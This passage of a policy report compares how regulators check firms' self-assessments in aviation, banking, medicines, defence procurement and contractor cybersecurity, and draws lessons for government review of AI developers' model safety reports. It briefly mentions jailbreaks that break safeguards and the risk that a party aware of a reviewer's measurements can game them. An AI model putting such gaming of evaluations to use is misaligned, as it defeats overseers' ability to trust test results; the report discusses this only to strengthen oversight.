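The evidence against delegation has limits. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year under the same system of delegation, with one passenger death in total. The House investigators examined only Boeing's representatives, not those of other manufacturers. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The 737 MAX case is good evidence of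 how a self-assessment can fail under a regulator's oversight, but not of how often that happens.

#### What the reforms changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, which closes the gap that let Boeing keep the simulator result to itself. The FAA must approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's delegated unit, and it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical system. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties.

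Changing how the FAA works has taken longer. Soon after the MAX's 20-month grounding ended, Bloomberg News reported that the inspector general still found the FAA's supervision of Boeing's representatives incomplete and its engineering staff too small. Congress had ordered an expert panel to examine the delegated units. The panel read 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, ran seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator’s report on Boeing*. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced interference, but warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

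The FAA had also taken back Boeing's power to declare each finished aircraft safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. View from the Wing's blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) recounts that officials tried to return the power in 2023. The inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for the decision, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the plan stopped.

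The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it again let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

Alternating weeks is an easy way to test whether a company's inspectors are as strict as the government's, since aircraft from the same factory go through both. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them, and may be less strict when the comparison is over. The FAA also called the results "comparable" without publishing the figures, so outsiders can't tell how close they were. And the trial covered only the inspection of finished aircraft. The failure that caused the crashes was in approving a design, which is closer to what an AI developer's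 risk assessment does.

Staffing remains a problem elsewhere in the FAA. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) describes an audit that found the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee maintenance at United Airlines. Newsday reported that FAA managers had told inspectors to do some inspections by video instead of postponing them, against the agency's own policy. Inspectors can miss or misidentify maintenance problems when they work remotely.

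In April 2026 the inspector general also criticised how the FAA had handled a risk in the 737 MAX's engines. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that an internal FAA review board, which had the final say, did not address all the concerns of the agency's accident investigators. The investigators had warned that the FAA's method for assessing risk "relied too heavily on human judgement".

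### Banking: firms that calculate their own risk

Banking gives better statistical evidence, because banks make many thousands of loans and researchers can see which ones go bad. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, large banks can use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, once a supervisor has approved the models.

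The basic capital requirement is 8% of the value of the bank's loans, weighted for risk. A €100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. If the bank's model estimates a chance of default low enough to halve the weight, the same loan needs €4 million. Since capital is expensive, the bank saves money when its model rates its loans as safer.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested what German banks did with this freedom in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, which appeared as a working paper in 2016 and in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules. The researchers could compare the two groups of loans at the same bank in the same economic conditions.

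The study found that the banks' models predicted too few defaults. In its 2016 version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models' estimates. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, yet needed less capital.

An honest mistake could explain part of the under-reporting, because the banks built their models on data from calm years and the financial crisis began soon after the rules took effect. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safe, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues also found more under-reporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

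The second study avoids differences between borrowers by looking at banks that lent to the same company. Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the chance that the company will default. Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014). Banks with less capital gave lower estimates than their better-capitalised partners. Across a whole portfolio, the gap was as large as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%. A bank reporting a ratio of 12% might have reported 9% with a stricter partner's estimates.

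Plosser and Santos's method shows that banks disagreed but cannot show which of them was right. A bank with little capital might have worse analysts, which would explain inaccurate estimates. It would not easily explain why the errors tended to save the bank money, or why a bank's estimates became more optimistic as its own capital fell.

Supervisors can check a bank's risk models most quickly in trading. The model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100, so with a good model, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. The supervisor counts the days when they did. Up to four such days don't affect the bank's capital requirement. From the fifth, the multiplier used to set that requirement rises, from 3 for an accurate model to 4 for one that fails ten times.

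Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng used these counts in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own estimates more often the next quarter. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. They concluded that banks' own risk figures were least informative when accurate figures mattered most.

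Supervisors had approved the models in all of these studies. Approval covers the method, but a bank still makes many choices when it applies the method to particular loans. Supervisors also had many complicated models to oversee, and some of the errors were too small to see in any single loan, so finding them took researchers with data from many banks.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the international group that writes these rules, responded by limiting how much banks can gain from using their own models. A bank that uses its own models must have a risk figure of at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. This floor protects against a badly biased model even if no supervisor notices the bias. But it also reduces the reward for building a more accurate model, and it works only because regulators have a standard calculation to compare against.

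### Medicines: a regulator that has the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not normally run its own clinical trials. Drug companies design the trials, pay for them and analyse the results, so the system relies on self-assessment as much as aviation does. The FDA's advantage is that it sees the underlying data. A company that applies to sell a new drug must submit the data for each patient, and FDA statisticians can repeat the company's analysis or change its assumptions to see whether the result holds. Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and clinics that took part and compare the submitted data with the original records.

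The FDA also usually knows about a trial before it starts, because companies need its permission to test a new drug on people in the US. They have to explain in advance what they will measure and how. If a trial fails, the company can't remove it from the FDA's files.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues, compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals.

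| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

According to the published articles, 48 of 51 trials were positive, or 94%. FDA reviewers assessing the same drugs counted 38 of 74, or 51%. Most of the difference came from unpublished trials, and the rest from articles that presented a weak result as a good one.

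The study is strong evidence that a reviewer with the full list of tests sees something quite different from a reader of the company's chosen results. It doesn't show that the FDA made better decisions than the doctor would have, because the antidepressants reached the market anyway. The FDA generally asks for two convincing trials and doesn't require every trial to succeed. An AI review body that receives a model report without a log of every evaluation is closer to the doctor's position.

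Inspections reveal problems that no re-analysis could. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), by the journalism professor Charles Seife, used FDA inspection documents to identify 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems, including false information in 22. Of the 78 journal articles about those trials, three mentioned the problems. The FDA had blacked out much of the material, so Seife could not work out how common such problems are.

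#### Who pays the reviewers?

Reviewing drugs takes many skilled people, and drug companies pay for a large share of them. Since 1992, companies have had to pay a fee when they ask the FDA to review a new drug. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Industry fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating medicines for people.

Similar fees would greatly increase the AI review bodies' budgets. At $4 million a model, reviewing 20 models a year would bring in $80 million, about what UK AISI spends in a year and more than five times CAISI's funding for 2026. The fees would be small for companies that spend far more on training. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for AI audits with a mix of public money and industry fees.

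A regulator might go easy on the companies that fund it. The FDA collects its fee whether or not it approves the drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry beforehand. In return for the money, it agrees to targets for how fast it reviews most applications, normally ten months for a standard drug and six for an urgent one.

Those deadlines may affect the FDA's decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were more likely to need a serious safety warning later, or to leave the market for safety reasons. The estimate is uncertain because FDA staff disputed the data and few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. Reviewers may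 also take longest over the difficult cases, which makes the effect of the deadline hard to separate from differences between the drugs. Even so, the study is a reason to keep a review body's funding separate from promises about its speed.

### What happens when the examiners leave?

The 737 MAX investigators blamed a shortage of staff, but they could not test this by rerunning the approval with more engineers. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Federal Reserve economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche describe a case that comes closer to an experiment.

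In the early 1980s, regional offices supervised American savings banks, which mainly lent money for houses. In 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff chose not to move, so the office examined savings banks less often for a couple of years while it hired and trained replacements. The rules stayed the same, and savings banks elsewhere kept their examiners.

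Kandrac and Schlusche compared savings banks in the five states with similar ones in other regions. The banks that had lost their examiners grew faster and put more money into risky assets such as commercial property. More of them later failed, and the failures cost the government's deposit insurance more.

The region's economy is the main alternative explanation. Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, and the 1986 collapse in oil prices ruined many borrowers. The collapse might explain why more savings banks failed there, but it can't explain why they had begun taking bigger risks in 1983 and 1984, before it happened. Texas also had loose rules for state-licensed savings banks, which may have made the missing examiners matter more than in a stricter state.

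The study is the best evidence here that the number of examiners matters in itself, because the staff losses were not a response to anything the savings banks had done. It also shows how easily a review body can lose its ability to review, since an office move was enough, without any budget cut or weakening of the law. CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026, could also be weakened by staff departures.

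An AI developer might respond to weak supervision differently from a savings bank. The savings banks could profit from it directly, because they kept the gains from risky loans while deposit insurance covered most of the losses. A developer that tests less saves time and computing power, but the largest developers have reputations and corporate customers to protect, and a visible accident would hurt them more than a bad loan would hurt a small savings bank.

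### Which lessons apply to AI?

AI reviewers already face a problem similar to the one with MCAS. Boeing assessed one version of the software and sold another, and an AI developer can do the same if it keeps training a model after testing it. Asking for the version number takes a few minutes, and in late 2016 it might have led the FAA to discover the redesign.

The bank studies suggest that a small review team should look first at the developers under the most pressure, such as one that has fallen behind its rivals or needs a release to raise money. Banks skewed their estimates in their own favour most when they were short of capital, so the team should expect these developers' assessments to be the weakest. The interest rates also show that a company's behaviour can contradict its report. If a developer tells the Commission that a model poses little risk but bars most of its own employees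 from using it, a reviewer has good reason to ask why.

Other features of these systems are harder to copy. Banks, airlines and drug companies have long records of past failures, so a regulator can check an estimate against what happened to similar loans or aircraft. AI has only a few recorded incidents, and none as large as those that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

| Field | How a regulator learns that a self-assessment was wrong | Typical delay |
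|---|---|---|
| Bank trading | Losses exceed the bank's estimate | A day |
| Bank lending | Borrowers default | A year or more |
| Medicines | FDA re-analysis or inspection; later, reports of side effects | Months before approval, or years after it |
| Airliners | Faults in service and accidents | Months or years (19 months from approval to the first crash of the 737 MAX) |
| AI models | Jailbreaks that outside testers find, or incidents that someone notices | Hours to months (about seven months for Anthropic's January break-in) |

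Testers can quickly show that a safeguard fails, but a review body can't get similar feedback on a claim that a model is very unlikely to help someone kill thousands of people. Even if the claim is wrong by a factor of ten, years may pass without such an attack. A bank supervisor would have the same problem if it could observe only the defaults that bankrupt a whole country.

The other fields also have standards that engineers, statisticians and accountants have refined over decades. FAA guidance prohibits designs in which a single sensor failure could cause a catastrophe, so an FAA engineer can check for that. An FDA statistician knows what a convincing trial looks like. Nobody has agreed on how many attempts a hacking evaluation needs, or how much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's capabilities. A product can meet settled standards and still be unsafe, as the FAA saw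 when it found that Boeing had broken no rules. But standards give a reviewer something to measure a report against and make it much easier to train new staff.

Speed may be the largest practical difference between reviewing AI and reviewing aircraft or drugs. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it nearly five years later. The FDA normally takes six months to review even an urgent drug. Reviewers get about a month at best before an AI release. If they discover a gap in their expertise, they probably won't have time to hire somebody, as an aviation regulator would.

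The FAA and the FDA can take their time because a company can't sell its product until they approve it. Likewise, a bank can't use its own model until its supervisor agrees. This power also helps regulators get information, since a drug company that withholds patient data only delays its own drug. AI developers don't need approval from any of the AI review bodies before releasing a model. If a developer takes two months to answer a request under Article 91, it can keep selling the model while the Commission waits.

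## What does research on procurement oversight recommend?

A government can refuse to buy an AI model even if it can't stop the company from releasing it. To use that power well, officials have to recognise a bad product, which is as hard for them as for an AI reviewer. For example, a navy that orders a warship depends on a shipyard that knows the ship better than any official, reports on its own progress and is paid when the navy accepts the ship. Scholars and auditors have studied buyers in this position for decades, and several of their remedies would suit an AI review body.

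### Smart buyers and intelligent customers

In *Sharing Power* (1993), the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that government should become a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants and can judge what it has received. He studied work that American governments had contracted out, including the federal telephone system, the clean-up of toxic waste sites and the production of nuclear weapons. Supporters of contracting out expected competition to protect the taxpayer, since a poor supplier would lose the next contract. Kettl found that the government rarely bought in truly competitive markets and was often a poor judge of what it had bought. These problems grew worse the further a market was from the ideal.

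Scholars disagree about how much a smart buyer has to know. Steven Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, argues that an agency has to specify its requirements, choose the right supplier and manage the contract, but need not know how to make what it buys. The British idea of the "intelligent customer" is more demanding, at least in the nuclear industry, where the UK regulator expects a company that hires contractors to keep enough in-house expertise to specify the work, supervise it and check the result technically.

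Kelman's recommendation is enough for buying office computers, because the buyer can see whether they work. An AI evaluation is closer to the nuclear case, because a browser trial that ended too early can look complete in the written record.

In 2018 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, examined a £330 million contract under which Capita ran support services for family doctors. According to *NAO slams troubled £330m Capita NHS primary care services outsourcing deal* (Flood, 2018), the auditors concluded that neither NHS England nor Capita had fully understood how complex and varied the service was. Buyers usually worry that the seller knows something they don't, but Capita didn't know either, much as OpenAI and Anthropic at first didn't know what their models had done during tests.

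A buyer can also have the right to check a supplier but not use it. Local Government Lawyer's *Whitehall improving on contract management "but a lot more to be done"* reports that in July 2013 the UK government announced significant overbilling, dating back to 2005, mainly on contracts with G4S and Serco for the electronic tagging of offenders. NAO's *Managing government suppliers* called on officials to use their contractual rights to information, audit and inspection, backed by fines and exclusion from future contracts. The European Commission has rough equivalents of all these rights over AI models, but has so far used only its power to request information.

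The people who negotiate with suppliers also need access to technical expertise. The NAO's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works with technology suppliers* found that commercial teams had not made full use of the government's own digital specialists. In a review body, lawyers might likewise decide what to ask a developer before an engineer has read the developer's report.

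### Keeping the decision in government hands

Under US rules, "inherently governmental functions" are tasks so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them, such as deciding what to buy and awarding the contract. Contractors may gather the evidence and draft the analysis for these decisions. Since 2011, federal guidance has also called for agencies to keep enough skilled employees to control critical work that contractors could legally do.

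The rule's weakness is that an official who knows too little to disagree with a contractor's draft can sign it and still comply. The EU's rules on testing AI models follow the same principle, since outside experts can run the tests but the Commission makes the decision. They have the same weakness if the Commission's staff can't question the experts' results.

The US Coast Guard went further and delegated much of the judgement itself to contractors. Its Deepwater programme aimed to replace or modernise the ships and aircraft that work far from shore. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as "lead systems integrator". The joint venture planned the fleet, managed the purchases and could choose its own parent companies as suppliers. The Coast Guard did this partly because it had too few acquisition staff to run such a large programme itself.

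In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that more than a year and a half into the contract, the Coast Guard still lacked much of what it needed to oversee the joint venture. The Coast Guard had nevertheless rated the first year's work at 87% and paid $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus.

The first boats were eight patrol boats that the joint venture had a shipyard, Bollinger, lengthen from 110 to 123 feet. Their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight in November 2006, after spending nearly $100 million on them. The Justice Department later sued Bollinger, alleging that it had calculated the hulls' strength more than once and reported the highest figure. Bollinger settled for $8.5 million in 2015. A government reviewer would face the same problem if an AI developer ran a safety test several times and reported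 only the most reassuring result.

The Coast Guard took over as its own integrator in 2007, but two years later it had filled only 717 of the 855 posts in its acquisition branch. In 2011 the GAO estimated that the programme could cost $29.3 billion, up from $24.2 billion in the 2007 plan and $17 billion in the original one. The joint venture was not responsible for all of that growth. The Coast Guard had added requirements after the attacks of September 2001, and costs kept rising under government management, so the total cost is weaker evidence against the arrangement than the buckled hulls and the generous first-year rating.

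### Second opinions on cost, performance and software

The Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office estimates what a weapon will cost, separately from the military service that wants it. In January 2024, the Air Force reported that the unit cost of its new nuclear missile, Sentinel, had risen by at least 37%. In July, a review that included the independent estimate put the increase at 81%, though six more months of information may explain some of the difference. The Pentagon considered the estimate but still decided to continue with the missile.

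A second office, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether weapons work. Congress created the post in 1983 because it doubted that the services would test their own weapons rigorously enough. The office approves the services' test plans, observes the testing and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, but it doesn't run most of the tests itself. A major weapon can't go into full-rate production until the director has reported.

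This division of labour would suit a small AI review body, because approving a test plan takes far fewer people than running the test. If UK AISI had agreed in advance how long a browser trial should run, which tools the model should have and when the testers could stop, a developer would have to explain ending the trial early. It would also be harder for the developer to drop an unwelcome test.

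The production rule is weaker than it sounds, however. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, when the manufacturer had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under officially low-rate production. An AI developer could similarly offer a model to millions of people as a "preview" while the review continued.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the testing office from 94 military and civilian staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Congress had not removed the office's duties, so about half as many people had to report on the same major weapons.

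NASA checks software in a similar way. Since 1993, a separate facility in West Virginia has performed "independent verification and validation" of the code for NASA's most critical missions. Verification checks whether the software meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification describes what the mission needs. The facility's analysts choose their own methods, report outside the project and have their own budget, so a project manager who is running late can't save time by cutting the checks.

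A government reviewer of AI evaluations needs both verification and validation. A developer can show that its model scored below a threshold, which is verification. A reviewer who accepts the developer's threshold skips validation, which is checking whether a model just below that threshold is safe to release.

NASA missed serious software errors in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which failed to reach the International Space Station on its first test flight in December 2019. Managers said afterwards that they had paid closer attention to SpaceX, whose methods were new to them, than to Boeing, which they had known for decades. Government reviewers could similarly check an AI developer too lightly because its past reports were unusually candid.

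### Advisers who may not sell

When an agency can't hire the experts it needs, it can use a federally funded research and development centre. These centres belong to universities, non-profit organisations or companies, and work mainly for the government under long contracts. An agency can show them confidential data from rival suppliers. In exchange, they cannot compete with private companies for government work.

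The Air Force set up the Aerospace Corporation, one of the best-known independent technical advisers, in 1960. The Air Force's previous missile adviser, Ramo-Wooldridge, also wanted to sell it equipment, and competitors objected to showing their designs to a rival. AI developers would probably object in the same way if a reviewer's adviser also sold models.

The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are also research centres of this kind. They could help CAISI test what information a model can provide about such weapons, because their staff already have the knowledge and security clearances. But a centre that depends on one agency for its income might hesitate to report that the agency's review was poor.

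Conflict-of-interest rules protect the government from ordinary contractors in three situations. A company may have confidential information that gives it an unfair advantage, it may help write the requirements for a contract and then bid for it, or it may have to judge its own work or that of a related company. The agency can exclude the company, keep the staff concerned off the work, or waive the rule.

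The last situation already arises in AI. Scale, which built the DualChem benchmark, sold a 49% stake to Meta in 2025, and Meta develops models that an agency might test with DualChem. Nothing suggests that Scale made the test easier for Meta, but the rules exist because an agency usually couldn't tell if a contractor had done so.

### Defence contractors that graded their own security

The closest parallel to AI self-assessment is the Pentagon's effort to protect military information held by its suppliers. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, must meet 110 security requirements written by the government's standards agency, NIST. The requirements cover areas such as access controls, encryption and plans for responding to a break-in. Companies had to comply by the end of 2017, according to the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors (DIBCAC,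 2020).

Each contractor scores itself and files the score in a government database. It starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so a contractor that meets none scores −203.

#### What the government found when it looked

According to PubKGroup, John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency said that only 25% of the companies his agency had assessed over several years met the standard. In Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022), David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that most vendors failed and that companies were reluctant to let officials look at their networks in case a bad result leaked. The assessed companies may not have been a random sample, so the share among all contractors may differ.

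The department's inspector general, DoD OIG, published five audits on the subject between 2018 and 2023 and found inconsistent compliance. In an audit of research contractors, DoD OIG reported that five had not used automated controls to protect sensitive information on removable storage devices, and four had not disabled user accounts after long inactivity. It traced the failures to contracting officers who had not checked whether the companies complied. Officials with access to the contractors' networks could have found most of these problems in an afternoon.

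In November 2019 the department began labeling the scores by how it had checked them. Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* reports that a contractor's own score counted as "basic" and received "low" confidence. Confidence rose to "medium" if government assessors reviewed the security plan and questioned the contractor. An on-site visit to validate the controls ranked higher.

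AI review bodies could copy this labelling with almost no extra work. The AI Office could mark each important claim in a model report as stated only by the developer, checked by staff against logs, or reproduced by staff. A minister deciding how worried to be about a model would then know how much of the assessment staff had verified.

#### From self-scoring to certification, and back

In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' cybersecurity instead of taking it on trust. Contractors complained about its cost and complexity, and in 2021 the department cut the programme from five levels to three. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), companies with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Most companies with sensitive defence information need a certificate from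 an accredited private assessor every three years, based on all 110 requirements. For the most critical information, government assessors check those 110 and another 24. Companies at every level must affirm each year that they still comply.

The department planned to introduce the rules over three years. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* gives the original schedule.

| Phase | Planned start | New requirement in contracts | Status in December 2026 |
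|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Certificate from a private assessor | Suspended |
| 3 | 2027 | Government assessment for the most critical information | Suspended |
| 4 | 2028 | All requirements in all applicable contracts | Suspended |

The Pentagon's CMMC programme never had enough assessors. By December 2025 it had 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number of contractors needing a certificate at about 80,000. Renewing each certificate every three years would require about 26,700 assessments a year, or nearly two a week for each lead assessor. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the programme needed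 thousands of assessors.

The GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could waive the requirement when necessary, and the auditors replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) concluded that the department had failed to authorise private assessors effectively. The auditors examined 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023. According to ExecutiveGov, the gaps they found included unsigned codes of conduct and unverified professional certificates. DoD OIG recommended withdrawing authorisation from any firm whose head of quality control lacked the required certificate.

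The Pentagon suspended private certification on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department) states in *About CMMC* that self-assessments and selected government assessments will continue. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that contracting officers were told in a 3 September memo to remove the outside assessments from their contracts.

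The department's main reason was cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small company that needed an outside certificate and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. The two groups of companies differ, but the figures suggest that most of the cost comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which companies must still do. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records a company's security only on the day it is done. An AI evaluation likewise describes a system only as it was when tested.

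Small contractors complained about the price of certification. At a hearing on 18 November, described in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessment and any repairs. He and other witnesses asked the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more carefully, so that fewer companies would need the certificate. The Pentagon's task force had already reached the same conclusion. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, but private certification had no restart date.

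Some of the demand for outside checks survived the pause in Phase 2 of CMMC. Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, surveyed contractors over the summer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78% were still working towards a certificate or already had one. Only 11% of the subcontractors said the larger companies they supplied had paused the requirement. Redspin profits from this demand, and companies that answer its survey probably care more about certification than most. Still, corporate customers of AI developers could apply similar pressure by refusing to buy a model that no outsider had checked.

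#### Are the scores more accurate now?

Contractors' average self-assessment score rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on a survey by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The rise could mean that companies improved their security, that they graded themselves more generously as the deadline approached, or both. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the companies had doubts about their scores. Even if the scores are accurate, the average contractor is still well short of the maximum of 110.

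Limited evidence from outside assessments suggests that contractors can also misjudge their readiness. In a survey described by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed on the first attempt. The other 37% presumably thought they were ready, and nearly all of the companies had paid for professional help. But the 63% is much higher than the 25% that government assessors found earlier, and contractors may have done better because they knew an assessor was coming.

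Without certification, the Pentagon relies more heavily on the False Claims Act. Under this law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who report the fraud can receive a share of what the government recovers.

*Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, an unsigned account from Forensic Legibility, describes a contractor that had a positive score on file while an assessment in its own records put it at −142, a loss of 252 of the 313 available points. The contractor corrected its entry three months after receiving a subpoena and paid $4.6 million to settle. In November 2026, two related companies that supply the Army and NASA, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*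 (2026), the Justice Department alleged inaccurate assessments and missing security plans, but no break-in.

Liability of this kind costs little to run and gives companies a financial reason to report honestly, but it is slow. The allegations against the ILC companies went back to January 2018, nearly nine years before the settlement. This liability works best against companies whose own files contradict their reports, and it does little about companies that never looked for problems.

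In another 2026 decision, the Pentagon went the opposite way. It directed its officials in September to accept certification by independent accounting firms in place of some of its own reviews of contractors' business systems, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*. Accounting already had licensed practitioners and settled standards. For CMMC, the Pentagon could build on NIST's existing standards but had to create a body of accredited assessors. AI evaluation currently has neither settled standards nor accredited assessors.

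### A signature without a check

A parallel scheme for software never required outside certification. In 2020 American officials discovered that hackers had entered federal agencies' systems through an update to software from SolarWinds. President Biden then ordered agencies to buy only from suppliers that developed their software securely. From 2024, a senior executive at each supplier had to sign a standard form stating that the company followed listed security practices, such as protecting the systems it used to build software. Companies could submit an outside assessment instead.

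In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement for software suppliers to sign a security form, calling it unproven and burdensome, though agencies may still use the form. The government had published no test of how many signed forms were accurate, so it ended the scheme without knowing whether the forms had made any software safer. The Pentagon knew that its suppliers' scores were unreliable only because its assessors had visited some of the suppliers. An AI review body could find out how reliable model reports are by fully checking a few each year, chosen at random, and publishing how many were accurate.

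### What AI procurement checklists can verify

Governments also buy AI systems, and some use checklists to decide whether a system is acceptable. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined how far experts could verify each requirement in two such checklists, the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, which the forum had tried out in Britain and Brazil. The paper assumed that the government had all the qualified reviewers it needed, so hiring alone would not close the gaps the paper found.

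| What the checklists ask for | What experts could check | What remained unsolved in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and representative data | Whether the people who labelled the data agreed, and whether known groups were under-represented | How much a given flaw in the data would affect the system's decisions, and how to check a model whose developer doesn't disclose its training data |
| Monitoring for unintended outcomes | Whether a chosen measurement had left its normal range | How to catch harms that nobody had thought to measure |
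| Continuing tests of accuracy | Results on several independent sets of data, with the hard cases reported separately | How to measure open-ended language models, especially if test questions had leaked into their training |

The problem of leaked questions also made OpenAI doubt Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Another problem is false alarms when a reviewer monitors many things at once. If a reviewer tracks 100 independent measurements, each with a 5% false alarm rate, more than 99% of checks will produce at least one false alarm. Ignoring single alarms would reduce this problem but might hide a real fault. Shen and colleagues also warn that an adversary who knows which measurements a reviewer uses can game them.

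Some requirements, such as fairness, can't be checked with technical tests alone. A system that predicts patients' medical costs can be accurate for every group and still be unfair if a hospital uses the predicted costs to estimate how ill patients are, because less is spent on people with poor access to care, even when they are just as ill. A reviewer who tested only the predictions would miss this.

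The World Economic Forum's checklist has one provision that an AI review body could adopt directly: suppliers should keep a log of the whole process, from building the model to testing and using it, so that others can audit it. A buyer can require this in the contract, but CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers choosing to keep such a log and share it.

Canada's directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, so it barely addresses whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Shen and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could certify that an AI model works only for approved uses, and gave the example of a drug-discovery model being used to design chemical weapons.

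### Where the comparison breaks down

The Pentagon can refuse to award a contract to a company that won't submit a score, but CAISI has nothing to withhold from a developer that gives it a poor report or none. The False Claims Act doesn't help, because it punishes false claims for government money and a voluntary safety report isn't a claim for money. Deliberately lying to a federal agency can be a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, so a developer that stopped a test too early would face little risk of prosecution.

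The European Commission is in a better position. It can fine developers and keep a model off the market, which gives it some of the leverage that a buyer gets from controlling payment under a contract, although it will usually have to use these powers after the model's release.

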